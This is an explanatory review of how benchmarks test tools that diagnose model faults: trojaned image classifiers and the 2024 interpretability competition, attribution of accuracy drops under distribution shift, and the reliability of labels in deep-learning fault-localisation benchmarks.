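No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine tools together, though the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. CLIP was less accurate and less consistent than people, so it would have been a poor substitute for human surveys in 2023.

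No tool reliably helped people find the style trojans, even though these were among the strongest in the network. The natural feature trojans worked less than half the time but were easier to find, so a trojan's strength is a poor guide to how easily people can find it. One likely reason for the difference is that a fork is still recognizable in a distorted picture, whereas a jaguar style is a texture spread over the whole image.

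### The 2024 competition

The best tool in that study led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. If people were only guessing on the four style trojans, they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that invited other researchers to beat that tool. Entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and new groups of 100 people took the same multiple-choice test.

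RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of one of the image-generator tools, set a new record. Casper and colleagues judged that FEUD, which redraws a reconstructed trigger, produced the most realistic pictures. Across the 2023 and 2024 results, at least one tool succeeded on each of the patch and natural-feature trojans, but the style trojans remained unsolved.

The second task was to identify four secret trojans in the same network by any means. All four had natural features as triggers and worked between 18% and 40% of the time. The entrants knew which wrong label each trojan produced but not what triggered it. Unlike the people in the survey, they had no list of options.

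| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generates patches and compares the network's confusions with those of a clean network | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Lists the words whose concepts affect the trojaned network more than a clean one | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs a trigger, captions it and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Generates varied pictures that the network associates strongly with the wrong label | 3 of 4 |
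| SNAFUE | Searches real photographs for patches that cause the wrong answer | 1 of 4 |

All five entries identified the spoon that made the network label pictures "lawn mower". Four identified the chair that triggered the label "coho salmon", although that trojan had the lowest success rate. These are good results, but four trojans are too few to rank the tools.

Both entries that identified all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This is reasonable when a buyer has the original network and suspects somebody has tampered with a copy. It would not help find a fault that ordinary training had put into both networks, because the comparison only reveals differences between them.

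### Does finding a trojan stand in for finding a natural fault?

The argument for using trojans is that they resemble the faults that ordinary test sets miss, because the tester hasn't thought of the trigger. The benchmark's builders do know the trigger, so they can check whether a tool's answer is right. Casper and colleagues argue that natural-feature trojans are the most realistic, because a network learns to link forks with cicadas in much the same way as an ordinary network learns to link forks with food.

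They also point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so finding one may be much easier than finding a natural fault. The competition report by Casper and colleagues calls the test "a basic sanity check" and acknowledges that some real faults will not resemble trojans.

The tests also gave the tools information that an engineer would usually lack, because every search started from the wrong label that the planted fault caused. To find an unknown fault in the same network, an engineer might have to repeat the search for each of 1,000 labels and then decide which patterns mattered. The survey therefore tested only whether the tools help people describe a known fault, not whether they help people detect one.

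There is some direct evidence that success on planted faults carries over to natural ones. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on nine natural weaknesses that earlier researchers had found partly by hand. In each, pasting one real object into a picture changed a network's answer. SNAFUE found patches that worked in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled the known ones. It also found new weaknesses, such as a cat that could make the network label an envelope "carton" and a young child that could make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle".

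SNAFUE was much less successful when the two classes had little in common. The researchers looked for real patches that would make a network classify clothing as traffic objects, since a car that makes this error could miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 patches caused the error in at least half of the pictures.

Natural faults can also be harder to describe. In one search involving two similar breeds of dog, many of the successful patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

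SNAFUE's results show that a tool that does fairly well on trojans can also find natural weaknesses. The researchers did not compare all nine tools on both, so the results don't show whether the best tool for trojans is also the best for natural faults. Failing the trojan test is a bad sign for a tool, but Casper and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it, because they used only 12 trojans and the results may depend on the survey's design.

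### Tests since 2025

The tools in these studies left most of the investigation to people. Some newer tools use language models to suggest explanations and test them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, an AI agent that investigates image models. The agent proposes a feature that a model might depend on, generates or edits pictures to test this, and writes a conclusion. It then creates new pictures with and without the feature. If the model's scores for the two groups are too similar, the agent starts another round, up to a limit of ten.

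The test used 130 models covering 18 kinds of dependence, such as a bird detector that depends on a beach background. Each fault was a rule added to a working detector. In the bird example, a second model checked for a beach background, and the rule lowered the detector's score if there wasn't one. This makes the ground truth very clear and lets the builders choose the fault's strength. But no network learned the fault in training, so the benchmark cannot show whether a white-box tool would detect a learned fault in a network's weights.

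SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than conclusions from earlier agents that did not check their own work. The scoring somewhat favoured SAIA because it used almost the same test that SAIA used to check itself. When a language model compared the conclusions with the true rules instead, it chose SAIA's in roughly 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two dependences each. When a model needed both features at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either feature was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An engineer who fixed only the first fault could easily believe the model was sound.

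SAIA also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, depended on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent checked this by comparing the detector's scores on generated pictures with and without crosswalks. The comparison supports the finding, although generated pictures may differ from real street scenes in other ways.

Attribution methods have also had some success outside images. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in the speech used to train a network to recognise emotions. An attribution method located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In the example shown, it also gave the cough some importance in a network trained on the original speech. The paper suggests that this second network really was somewhat sensitive to coughs, because its training data probably contained very few of them. That may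 be right, but a user with only the second network might conclude that it had a planted fault.

People still help check some automated tools. *SpurLens* (2025) describes a tool that searches for cues that mislead models that process both pictures and text. It measures how much a model's performance changes when a cue is present, and uses an object detector to decide which pictures contain the cue. When people made that decision instead for 20 object-cue pairs, the results were almost the same (correlation 0.988). This shows that the tool measures the cues accurately, but not that an engineer would draw the right conclusion from its report.

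Testing whether explanation tools help people find a planted fault requires people to use the explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining image models, describes a way to have people do this for about $50 per test. Participants study a few pictures with a classifier's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on new pictures without help. People who had seen uninformative explanations made worse predictions than people who had seen none.

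## How can a benchmark test tools that explain failures under distribution shift?

A trojaned network contains its fault whatever data it is given, so a benchmark can label the network itself. But a network may work under one distribution shift and fail under another, so a benchmark for these failures has to label each combination of network and shift.

A large shift in the data does not necessarily mean that a model is failing. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a tumour classifier tested at two outside sites. The images at both sites differed a lot from those at its home site, but performance dropped substantially at only one. A tool that reported only the change in the data would flag both sites without showing which one had the drop in performance.

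The same change can affect two models differently. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label 85% of the time, then varied that percentage. They tested a method that divides a drop in performance among its possible causes. The method attributed the whole drop to the changed colours for an ordinary network, which relied on colour, but attributed almost nothing to them for a network trained to perform well on every combination of colour and label.

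### Changed inputs and changed labels

Suppose a car maker uses its road-sign classifier in a new country. If people there drive more at night, the mix of pictures changes but each picture still has the same correct label, which researchers call covariate shift. If a familiar-looking sign stands for a different rule there, the same picture needs a different label. This change in the relation between inputs and labels is often called concept drift.

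The two problems need different repairs. Adding night pictures, or giving more weight to the existing ones, may fix the first problem, but it won't fix the second, because the old labels are wrong for the new country.

A change in the relation may not come from a fault in the network. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a network that outlines brain lesions and scores badly at a new hospital. The hospital may have a different scanner, or its radiologists may draw the outlines differently. In the second case, the score could fall even if the network's outlines were as good as before.

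### Sharing out a drop in accuracy

Suppose the sign classifier is right 90% of the time in its home country. Its accuracy would fall to 84% if only the inputs changed and to 80% if only the relation between inputs and labels changed. In the new country both change, and its accuracy is 70%. The two changes lower accuracy by 6 and 10 points separately but by 20 together, so someone has to decide how to divide the extra 4 points between them.

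Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Here the players are the possible changes. The value of a set of changes, Val, is the change in performance when only those changes happen. The share of a change d is

*Attr(d) = (1 ÷ n) × sum over all sets C without d of [Val(C with d) − Val(C)] ÷ N(C)*

where n is the number of possible changes and N(C) is the number of sets without d that are the same size as C. This gives the average effect of adding d, over every order in which the changes could happen.

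Two changes can be made in only two orders. Changing the inputs causes a 6-point drop if it comes first and a 10-point drop, from 80% to 70%, if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8 points. Changing the relation causes a 10-point drop if it comes first and a 14-point drop if it comes second, so its share is 12 points. The rule divides the extra 4 points, which are lost only when both changes are made, equally between them.

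The method estimates the 84% by reweighting the old pictures, because nobody has pictures from a country where only the inputs changed. If night pictures make up 10% of the old data and 70% of the new, each old night picture counts seven times and each old day picture counts a third. For more complicated data, the method trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and calculates the weights from the classifier's probabilities. Reweighting cannot account for night pictures if the old data contain none.

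The method also needs to know which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y by multiplying X by a fixed number, say 0.5. In one world X is Y plus random noise, and the average of Y moves from 0 to 2. In another Y is X plus random noise, and the average of X moves from 0 to 2. The average squared error rises by the same amount in both:

*(1 − 0.5)² × (2² − 0²) = 1*

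The correct diagnosis is a change in Y in the first world and a change in X in the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that the direction of cause cannot, in general, be inferred from observational data alone, so a benchmark has to specify it.

### A different answer for the same drop

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It compares the old and new relations only on inputs that occur in both datasets. To do this, it defines a shared population that gives the most weight to inputs common in both:

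*s(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))*

Here p(x) and q(x) measure how common input x is in the old and new data. DISDE then splits the rise in error into three terms:

1. *error on the shared population with the old relation − error on the old data*
2. *error on the shared population with the new relation − error on the shared population with the old relation*
3. *error on the new data − error on the shared population with the new relation*

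The first term is large when the new data contain more of the difficult inputs that training already covered. The second term measures the change in the relation between inputs and labels. The third term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In the sign example, suppose the only relevant difference between pictures is whether they were taken by day or at night. The shared population then contains 28% night pictures.

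| Mix of pictures | Share taken at night | Accuracy, old relation | Accuracy, new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Shared population | 28% | 88.2% | 77% |
| New data | 70% | 84% | 70% |

DISDE's steps go from 90% to 88.2%, then to 77%, then to 70%, so its terms are 1.8, 11.2 and 7 points. The first and third terms add up to 8.8 points for the inputs, and the second is the 11.2 points for the relation. The Shapley rule gives 8 points for the inputs and 12 for the relation.

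A third approach is to test the causes in a fixed order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) first checks for changes in the population's composition and inputs, then attributes whatever remains to the model's degradation. In the sign example, this kind of rule gives 6 and 14.

None of these answers is wrong. The Shapley rule averages over the possible orders, DISDE compares the relations where the data overlap, and the third rule gives the inputs priority. The gap between the answers can also be wider. If the four accuracies were the same but the old data had no night pictures, DISDE would compare the relations only on day pictures and split the drop 10 and 10.

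A benchmark whose only label is "8 and 12" would therefore mark a correct DISDE report as wrong. Builders who control the data can avoid this by creating all four situations and publishing the accuracy in each, so that anyone can calculate the correct Shapley or fixed-order split. To score DISDE, they also need the two accuracies on the shared population. The work grows quickly, since five possible changes produce 32 combinations.

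Some tools address other questions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a tool that first looks for a subgroup on which the model's performance has fallen unacceptably. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) examines how performance on the old data changes when a model trained on shifted data replaces the original. A benchmark cannot score either tool's output against a breakdown of a single model's performance drop.

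### Tests on changes with a known cause

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with five variables. When they changed one or two of the relations between these variables, the method attributed the drop in the model's performance to the right ones. In one test they changed two relations, but the model hardly used one of them, and the method correctly attributed the whole drop to the other. In another test both changes mattered, but the researchers did not know exactly how much each contributed, so they could check only whether the method identified the right changes.

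They then used an image generator to make faces with nine controllable attributes, such as glasses or a smile. They altered between one and six of the relations that determine these attributes, and told the method how many they had altered. It identified the altered relation every time when there was only one, 72% of them when there were two, and between 85% and 93% when there were three or more. The scores for three or more are less impressive than they look, because when six had changed, picking six of the nine candidates at random would get 67% right on average. The labels were also slightly unfair to the method, since some of the listed changes may not have affected accuracy.

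The third test used real intensive-care records. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths among patients in the Midwest, then tested it on patients in the South. They had deliberately left out many older Midwestern patients, so they knew that age was part of the problem. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 available Southern records. This supports the diagnosis of age, but the researchers had no known correct value to compare with the 29.5%.

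Small samples make such percentages unreliable. In an artificial test with 100 examples, the typical error in an attribution was over 0.1, about as large as the attributions themselves. With 50,000 examples, it was below 0.05.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census records, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They trained one model on records from West Virginia, without information on education, and tested it on records from Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. They trained two others on samples with too many young people. They also compared two ways of training a network to classify satellite images, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

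| Model and change | Difficult but familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: education left out, new state | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Jobs: trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Jobs: too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images: ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images: DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

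DISDE identified the right kind of change in all three job tests, and the repairs it suggested raised accuracy. Adding education to the first model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Collecting data on all ages raised the second model's accuracy from 66% to 73%, and reweighting the existing data raised the third model's from 69% to 80%.

In the first of these tests, the label given to a shift depends on which variables the model uses. If education is one of the model's inputs, a better-educated population counts as a change in the inputs. Without education, two people with identical inputs may have different chances of having a job in the two states, so the same difference in education counts as a change in the relation between inputs and employment.

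The satellite test has a similar complication. DANN trains a network to turn old and new images into features that are hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the loss from the changed relation grew, and the total hardly improved, at 7.0 points compared with 7.4. However, DISDE analysed each network using that network's own features. The two rows are therefore based on different features of the same images, and a benchmark with one label for both networks would also have to use the same features for both.

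### Faults in the data pipeline

Inputs can also appear to change when the world has not. Suppose a music service uses a model to predict which customers will cancel. If the recorded listening time falls, customers may be listening less, or the software may have failed to match them to their listening records and filled in zeros. Customers are more likely to cancel only in the first case.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated both cases with real customer data. They then tried to estimate the model's new F1 score without new labels. The F1 score combines the share of the model's warnings that are right with the share of cancellations it catches. Importance weighting, the reweighting described above, assumes that the customers changed. The version of optimal transport they tested pairs new records with old ones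 and keeps the old labels, so it assumes that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming the score stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of listening time | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the method did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

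Leest and colleagues proposed reproducing both kinds of change on old, labelled data. They tested this with six simulated faults: missing values, failed matches between tables, outdated summaries, delays in processing events, changed conversion rules and partly completed software updates. They used three datasets on cancellations, taxi trips and loans, plus 12 from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

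This design provides unusually good ground truth because the researchers could run the model on the same records with and without a fault and measure exactly how much a repair would improve performance. On the TableShift data with missing values, their method's estimate of the current F1 score was wrong by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting. Its estimate of the gain from a repair was wrong by 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a baseline that assumes no gain.

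In the sixth week of a simulated 12-week example, the most visible fault was a failed match that affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Fixing a faulty conversion of payment types would have helped more. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers did not establish.

In the main tests, the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified each fault. In another test with four faults at once, the estimates improved as the researchers revealed more of the faults. They did not test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool estimates a fault's effect, and would need another stage to measure whether the tool can find the fault.

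### Generated shifts

For pictures, a benchmark builder can create a shift by asking an image generator for the same objects in a new setting, but the generator may change something else too. When Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for plates in grass, a standard image classifier recognised only 2% of them, which made the grass background seem to be the problem.

The real cause was that the generated plates were almost all empty, while plates in the classifier's training pictures usually had food on them. Vendrow and colleagues therefore built a generator, ImageNet\*, that imitates the original pictures more closely. For each class, they used the training pictures to learn an artificial word that makes Stable Diffusion produce similar objects, then put that word into prompts such as "a photo of a … in the grass".

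With these pictures, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when the plates were in grass, but it fell to 6% when the plates were empty. The researchers also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in grass, and these photos confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

A benchmark made from the first set of pictures would have had the wrong label, so it would have rewarded a tool that attributed the failure to the grass and penalised one that attributed it to the missing food.

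Automatic checks may not catch this kind of mistake. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, to remove pictures that did not show the requested object or setting. A picture of an empty plate in grass shows both, so it can pass this filter. People who checked a sample of the pictures also judged only the object and setting, so their approval does not rule out other changes either. A better check is to generate pictures with no requested shift and compare them with real ones. Stable Diffusion's ordinary plates were also nearly all empty, so this comparison would have exposed the problem without any pictures of plates in grass.

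Vendrow and colleagues released generated images for 23 shifts and used them to compare classifiers. To test diagnosis tools, a benchmark builder would also have to record which shifts harm which classifier, and include some harmless shifts as controls.

### No shared benchmark yet

A short search found methods from 2025 and 2026 for diagnosing shifts but no shared benchmark for comparing them, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Leest and colleagues each built their own tests, so their results do not show which method is best.

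The closest candidate is WhyShift, a collection of tabular datasets for studying different types of shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Many natural shifts could be added. For example, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between places, taken from three datasets.

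Real distribution shifts are hard to label. When data from two states differ in hundreds of ways, nobody has a record of how much each difference contributed to a model's mistakes. Researchers can estimate these contributions with an existing method such as DISDE, which *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies to a model that makes predictions from tables. But if a benchmark used DISDE's estimates as its ground truth, a new tool would score well by agreeing with them, even where they were wrong.

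## How reliable are the labels when the fault is a training mistake?

A training mistake seems easier to label than a distribution shift, because there is often a record of the change that fixed it. Suppose a developer sets the sign classifier's learning rate much too high, so each training step moves the weights too far and accuracy never gets above 30%. A colleague lowers the rate and accuracy rises to 90%. A benchmark can store both versions of the training program and take its label from the repair, in this case "wrong learning rate".

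Software engineers have built several benchmarks whose labels name wrong choices in building or training a network, such as an unsuitable activation function, the wrong loss or too few epochs (passes through the training data). Such a label is reliable if the repair recorded with it works and no other repair works equally well. But the recorded repair sometimes fails, and often dozens of others work just as well.

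### Tools that watch the training

Most of the tools need more than the finished network. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares four of them. One of the four, DeepFD, trains the suspect network 20 times and records how the loss, the weights and other quantities change. It passes these records to three classifiers, which its developers trained on programs with injected mistakes. The classifiers can report five mistakes: a wrong activation function, loss, learning rate, number of epochs or optimiser (the rule for updating the weights).

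DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT each add a few lines to the training program that check for warning signs, such as weights that stop changing. UMLAUT also checks the network's design. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program's code without training the network. One rule is that the weights in a layer should not all start at the same value.

These tools need the training program and data, so a buyer who has only the finished network cannot use them. The labels also depend on how the network was trained. "Too few epochs," for example, describes the training process, and the weights alone may not reveal it.

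### Mistakes collected from developers

DeepFD's developers tested their tool on 58 faulty models with repaired versions, collected from GitHub and Stack Overflow. According to Humbatova and colleagues, Jinhan Kim and others later checked these models. They first compared each model, its data and its repair with the original post. They then ran both versions and dropped any model whose fault did not appear or whose repair brought no statistically significant improvement. Only nine models remained, all from Stack Overflow.

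*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined five benchmarks, including DeepFD's. Of the 490 faults in these benchmarks, 185 were unsuitable for the study, often because the original source was missing or the entry was only a "how to" question. In seven entries of one benchmark, Defects4ML, the "faulty" program was identical to the repaired one or differed only in details such as variable names.

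The researchers counted a remaining fault as realistic if the faulty code, the repair and the training data all matched the source and the data was realistic.

| Benchmark | Faults examined | Faulty code matches | Repair matches | All four conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 58 | 54 | 29 |
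| SFData | 142 | 50 | 114 | 1 |
| All | 305 | 161 | 222 | 47 |

Only 15% of the faults met all four conditions. Defects4ML did best, and it is the only one of the five built specifically as a general benchmark. Three of the others, DeepLocalize, DeepFD and SFData, came from teams testing their own tools. Jahangirova and colleagues warn that such teams may unconsciously choose faults and repairs that suit their tool.

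Many of the mismatches come from gaps in the posts. In one post, a developer asked why a model for predicting chemical toxicity never gave a negative number. The cause was its last activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The benchmark's builders took the list of correct answers shown in the post, arranged it in eight columns and used it as the training data in place of the developer's own. The benchmark kept the wrong activation function, but the task no longer made sense.

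A label can be correct even when a realism condition fails. A fault that the builders invented can still test a tool if they recorded it correctly, much as an injected fault can. The label is wrong when the builders add a second fault without recording it. In DeepLocalize, for example, they sometimes shortened the training or used less data than the original developer had. A tool that reported "too few epochs" could then receive a lower score for a correct diagnosis.

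Rebuilding a fault from a short post also leaves a lot to the builder's judgement. DeepFD and DeepLocalize share 34 sources, but the programs the two teams built from them are not identical.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, running each faulty and repaired program 20 times. They used 46 of the 47 realistic faults and 44 from SFData, a collection of mistakes in the dimensions of the arrays that pass between layers. They dropped the two conditions on data for the SFData faults, which usually crash the program whatever the data. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults, including 29 from SFData. A program that crashes produces no trained network to inspect, so at most 20 of the reproduced faults could be useful for testing a tool on trained networks.

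Some of the other failures came from old software that no longer runs, but this was rare in Defects4ML, which lists the software versions each program needs. The researchers reproduced 12 of its 29 realistic faults. In nine others the recorded repair made no significant difference, and in two it made the network worse. A label based on a repair that does not help is hard to defend, but the test was strict, because the worst of the 20 repaired networks had to do at least as well as the best of the 20 faulty ones.

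AIFaultBench reproduced faults from 105 repositories, showing that faithful reproduction is possible with enough work. But those faults are not in trained networks, so they do little to fill this gap.

Two of the nine models that passed the check of DeepFD's benchmark also have problems, because they come from posts that Jahangirova and colleagues use as examples of unrealistic faults. In one post, the author wanted to recognise handwritten digits, but the program trains on rows that are all ones or all zeros. In the other, a digit classifier was only 10% accurate because of a mistake in preparing the data, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each training step. Its label therefore lists three mistakes, and a tool that found only the real one would get a third of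 the marks.

### Mistakes injected by a program

DeepCrime injects mistakes automatically, so there is no doubt about what changed. Its 24 mutation operators, which its developers based on 793 real faults, each make one defined change to a working program, such as replacing the optimiser or the loss. DeepCrime then trains the network with that mistake. Other mutation programs alter a network after training, for example by deleting a layer. This is much faster, but the changes are not based on mistakes that programmers make.

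*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, started with 850 DeepCrime networks, called mutants, for six tasks. The researchers kept only mutants that did significantly worse than the original network. They removed those with faulty training data, which the tools were not built to handle, and those whose drop in performance was very large or very small. Where a mutation operator had several suitable mutants for the same task, they picked one at random. This left 25 mutants. The comparison of tools that locate faults used 13 of them, because DeepDiagnosis could not handle three of the six tasks.

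DeepCrime makes one change at a time, but 38% of the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues examined involve several changes, and one involves 13. They estimate that DeepCrime's operators could reproduce only 20% of the 305 faults. The share rises to 43% if SFData and TFBugs2018 are excluded, which contain mostly errors that DeepCrime does not cover.

Mined faults also cover a narrow range. Of the 90 that use a well-known public dataset, 52 use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that even simple networks can learn. Jahangirova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants, because the mutants were larger networks trained on more data. A benchmark that contains only mined faults may therefore make tools look better than they are.

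### When several repairs work

Even when the listed repair is correct, others may work too. If the sign classifier has not finished learning, more epochs might help, but so might a higher learning rate. A benchmark that lists only "too few epochs" would mark a diagnosis of "learning rate too low" as wrong.

Humbatova and colleagues looked for these other repairs with a method called neutrality analysis. The search starts from the faulty network and works as follows:

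1. Make every possible single change from a fixed list, such as multiplying the learning rate by ten, halving the number of epochs or deleting a layer.
2. Train each resulting network ten times and average its performance.
3. Record a network as an alternative repair if it does at least as well as the recorded repair.
4. Take the five best networks that do at least as well as the one they came from, and repeat the process from each of them, for up to 48 hours.

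On average, the search found 69 alternative repairs for each injected fault and 28 for each real one. It found none for four of the 22 faults. The alternatives performed at best slightly better than the recorded repairs.

The researchers then scored each tool twice, first against the recorded repair and then against whichever accepted repair matched its answer best. The main score was

*recall = mistakes in the label that the tool reports ÷ all mistakes in the label*

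For one real fault, the label lists four wrong settings: the learning rate, number of epochs, loss function and activation function. DeepFD reported the first two and a wrong optimiser, so its recall was 0.5. Its recall rose to 1 when alternatives to the label were also accepted. The table gives averages over all 22 faults. It includes GPT-4, a 2023 language model that the 2025 study added to the comparison.

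| Tool | What it examines | Average time | Recall, recorded repair only | Recall, alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 20 training runs | 278 seconds | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | Program code | 9 seconds | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | One training run and the network's design | 41 seconds | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | One training run | 14 seconds | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Program code | 15 seconds | 0.84 | 0.91 |

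Accepting alternative repairs nearly doubled DeepFD's recall but did not change the ranking of the tools. The first column of scores is too strict because it penalises answers that would repair the network. The second is probably too generous because the search for alternatives keeps changes that make no difference, and a tool can get credit for naming them. For one real fault, the 13 alternatives differed from the recorded repair in an average of 9.5 out of 12 settings, and some of those differences may have had nothing to do with the fault.

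Benchmark builders could avoid this by undoing each change in a repair, one at a time, and keeping only the changes needed to fix the fault. This would take a lot of computing, because every test means training the network several times. According to the 2025 study, nobody has yet worked out how to trim repairs in this way.

DeepFD usually reports about three of the five types of mistake it can detect, so its scores should also be compared with random guessing. Nine of the 13 injected faults were of a type it can report, and it named the right type for four of them. Picking the same number of types at random would have named the right one for about five. Nine faults are too few to prove that DeepFD does no better than chance, but they give no evidence that it does better.

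UMLAUT reported that the final activation function, softmax, was missing from every network, including those that already had it. Humbatova and colleagues removed such misleading advice before scoring, so the published figures understate how many false leads a developer would have to check.

### Why GPT-4 did so well

GPT-4 found every injected mistake and had a recall of 0.62 on the real ones, twice that of the best dedicated tool. It suggested six or seven problems for each program, which helps recall, but its lead did not come only from longer lists. On average, 39% of the mistakes it named were in the recorded label, compared with at most 23% for the other tools. One of the researchers matched its answers to the fault types by hand, which required some judgement.

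The real faults came from public posts, and GPT-4's training data may have included the posts and their answers. This can't explain all of GPT-4's lead, because it did even better on the injected faults. But those faults were changes to programs for familiar tasks such as recognising digits, and good settings for such tasks are easy to find online. GPT-4 could do well by flagging unusual settings, so it might be much less help to a developer with a new kind of network.

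The study's repair test supports this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4 a program and asked it to choose good settings, without telling it what was wrong. Its suggestions brought all seven faulty versions of a news classifier to 81% accuracy, compared with 82% for the original. In an early trial, the researchers also showed GPT-4 the faulty settings, and its suggestions hardly changed. GPT-4 was therefore probably suggesting standard settings for the task, without needing to diagnose the fault.

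For all the tools, the researchers measured success as

*improvement rate = (score after the tool's repair − faulty score) ÷ (score after the recorded repair − faulty score)*

A rate of 1 means the tool's repair worked as well as the recorded one. GPT-4's median was 1.0. AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool, scored 0.18, while trying random settings for 20 times the network's normal training time scored 0.55. A repair test can show that a tool produces a good network, but even random changes can do that, so it is not a substitute for testing whether the tool can identify the fault.

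### Checking injected faults in transformers

The tools above include little that is specific to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer relies on attention, a calculation that lets each word draw on information from other words, and mistakes in this calculation can be hard to notice. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a software library combined three sets of attention weights into one but left the old sets in place. Anyone who then tried to adapt the model could train the old weights by mistake, though they no longer affected its output. The program ran without errors and the loss went down, but the model's behaviour stayed the same.

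Jahan and colleagues built DEFault-bench to test whether tools can trace such faults. It uses seven small transformers, with up to 125 million weights each, and nine language tasks. Each injected fault has a configuration with seven parts:

*(model, task, component, fault category, variant, layers, severity)*

For example, the builders might take GPT-2, an early language model, on a next-word prediction task and weaken the mask in one layer. The mask hides later words from the model, and the severity sets how many of them become visible. There are 52 mutation operators, covering 45 causes in 12 categories. Each faulty network has only one fault, so the label names the injected cause and does not depend on a repair.

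For each fault, the builders first confirmed that the injection had changed only the intended part of the network, and by the right amount. They then trained the faulty network and a clean copy five times each. Both used the same five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), so each pair of runs differed only in the fault.

They kept a fault only if a statistical test on the five differences gave a probability below 5%. If the fault has no effect, the chance that the faulty network does worse in all five pairs is

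*(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%*

The next lowest result the test can give is 2/32, or about 6%, so a fault passes only if it does harm with every seed. Of 4,096 faults, 2,778 passed. Even if all 1,318 rejected faults were harmless, only about 40 other harmless faults should have passed by chance, or 1.5% of the 2,778. These labels are therefore much better supported than most of the mined ones.

However, the test has no minimum for the size of the drop. A fault that lowered accuracy by a tiny amount with every seed would pass, even though a developer might not care about it. DeepCrime, by contrast, also requires the effect to be more than negligible.

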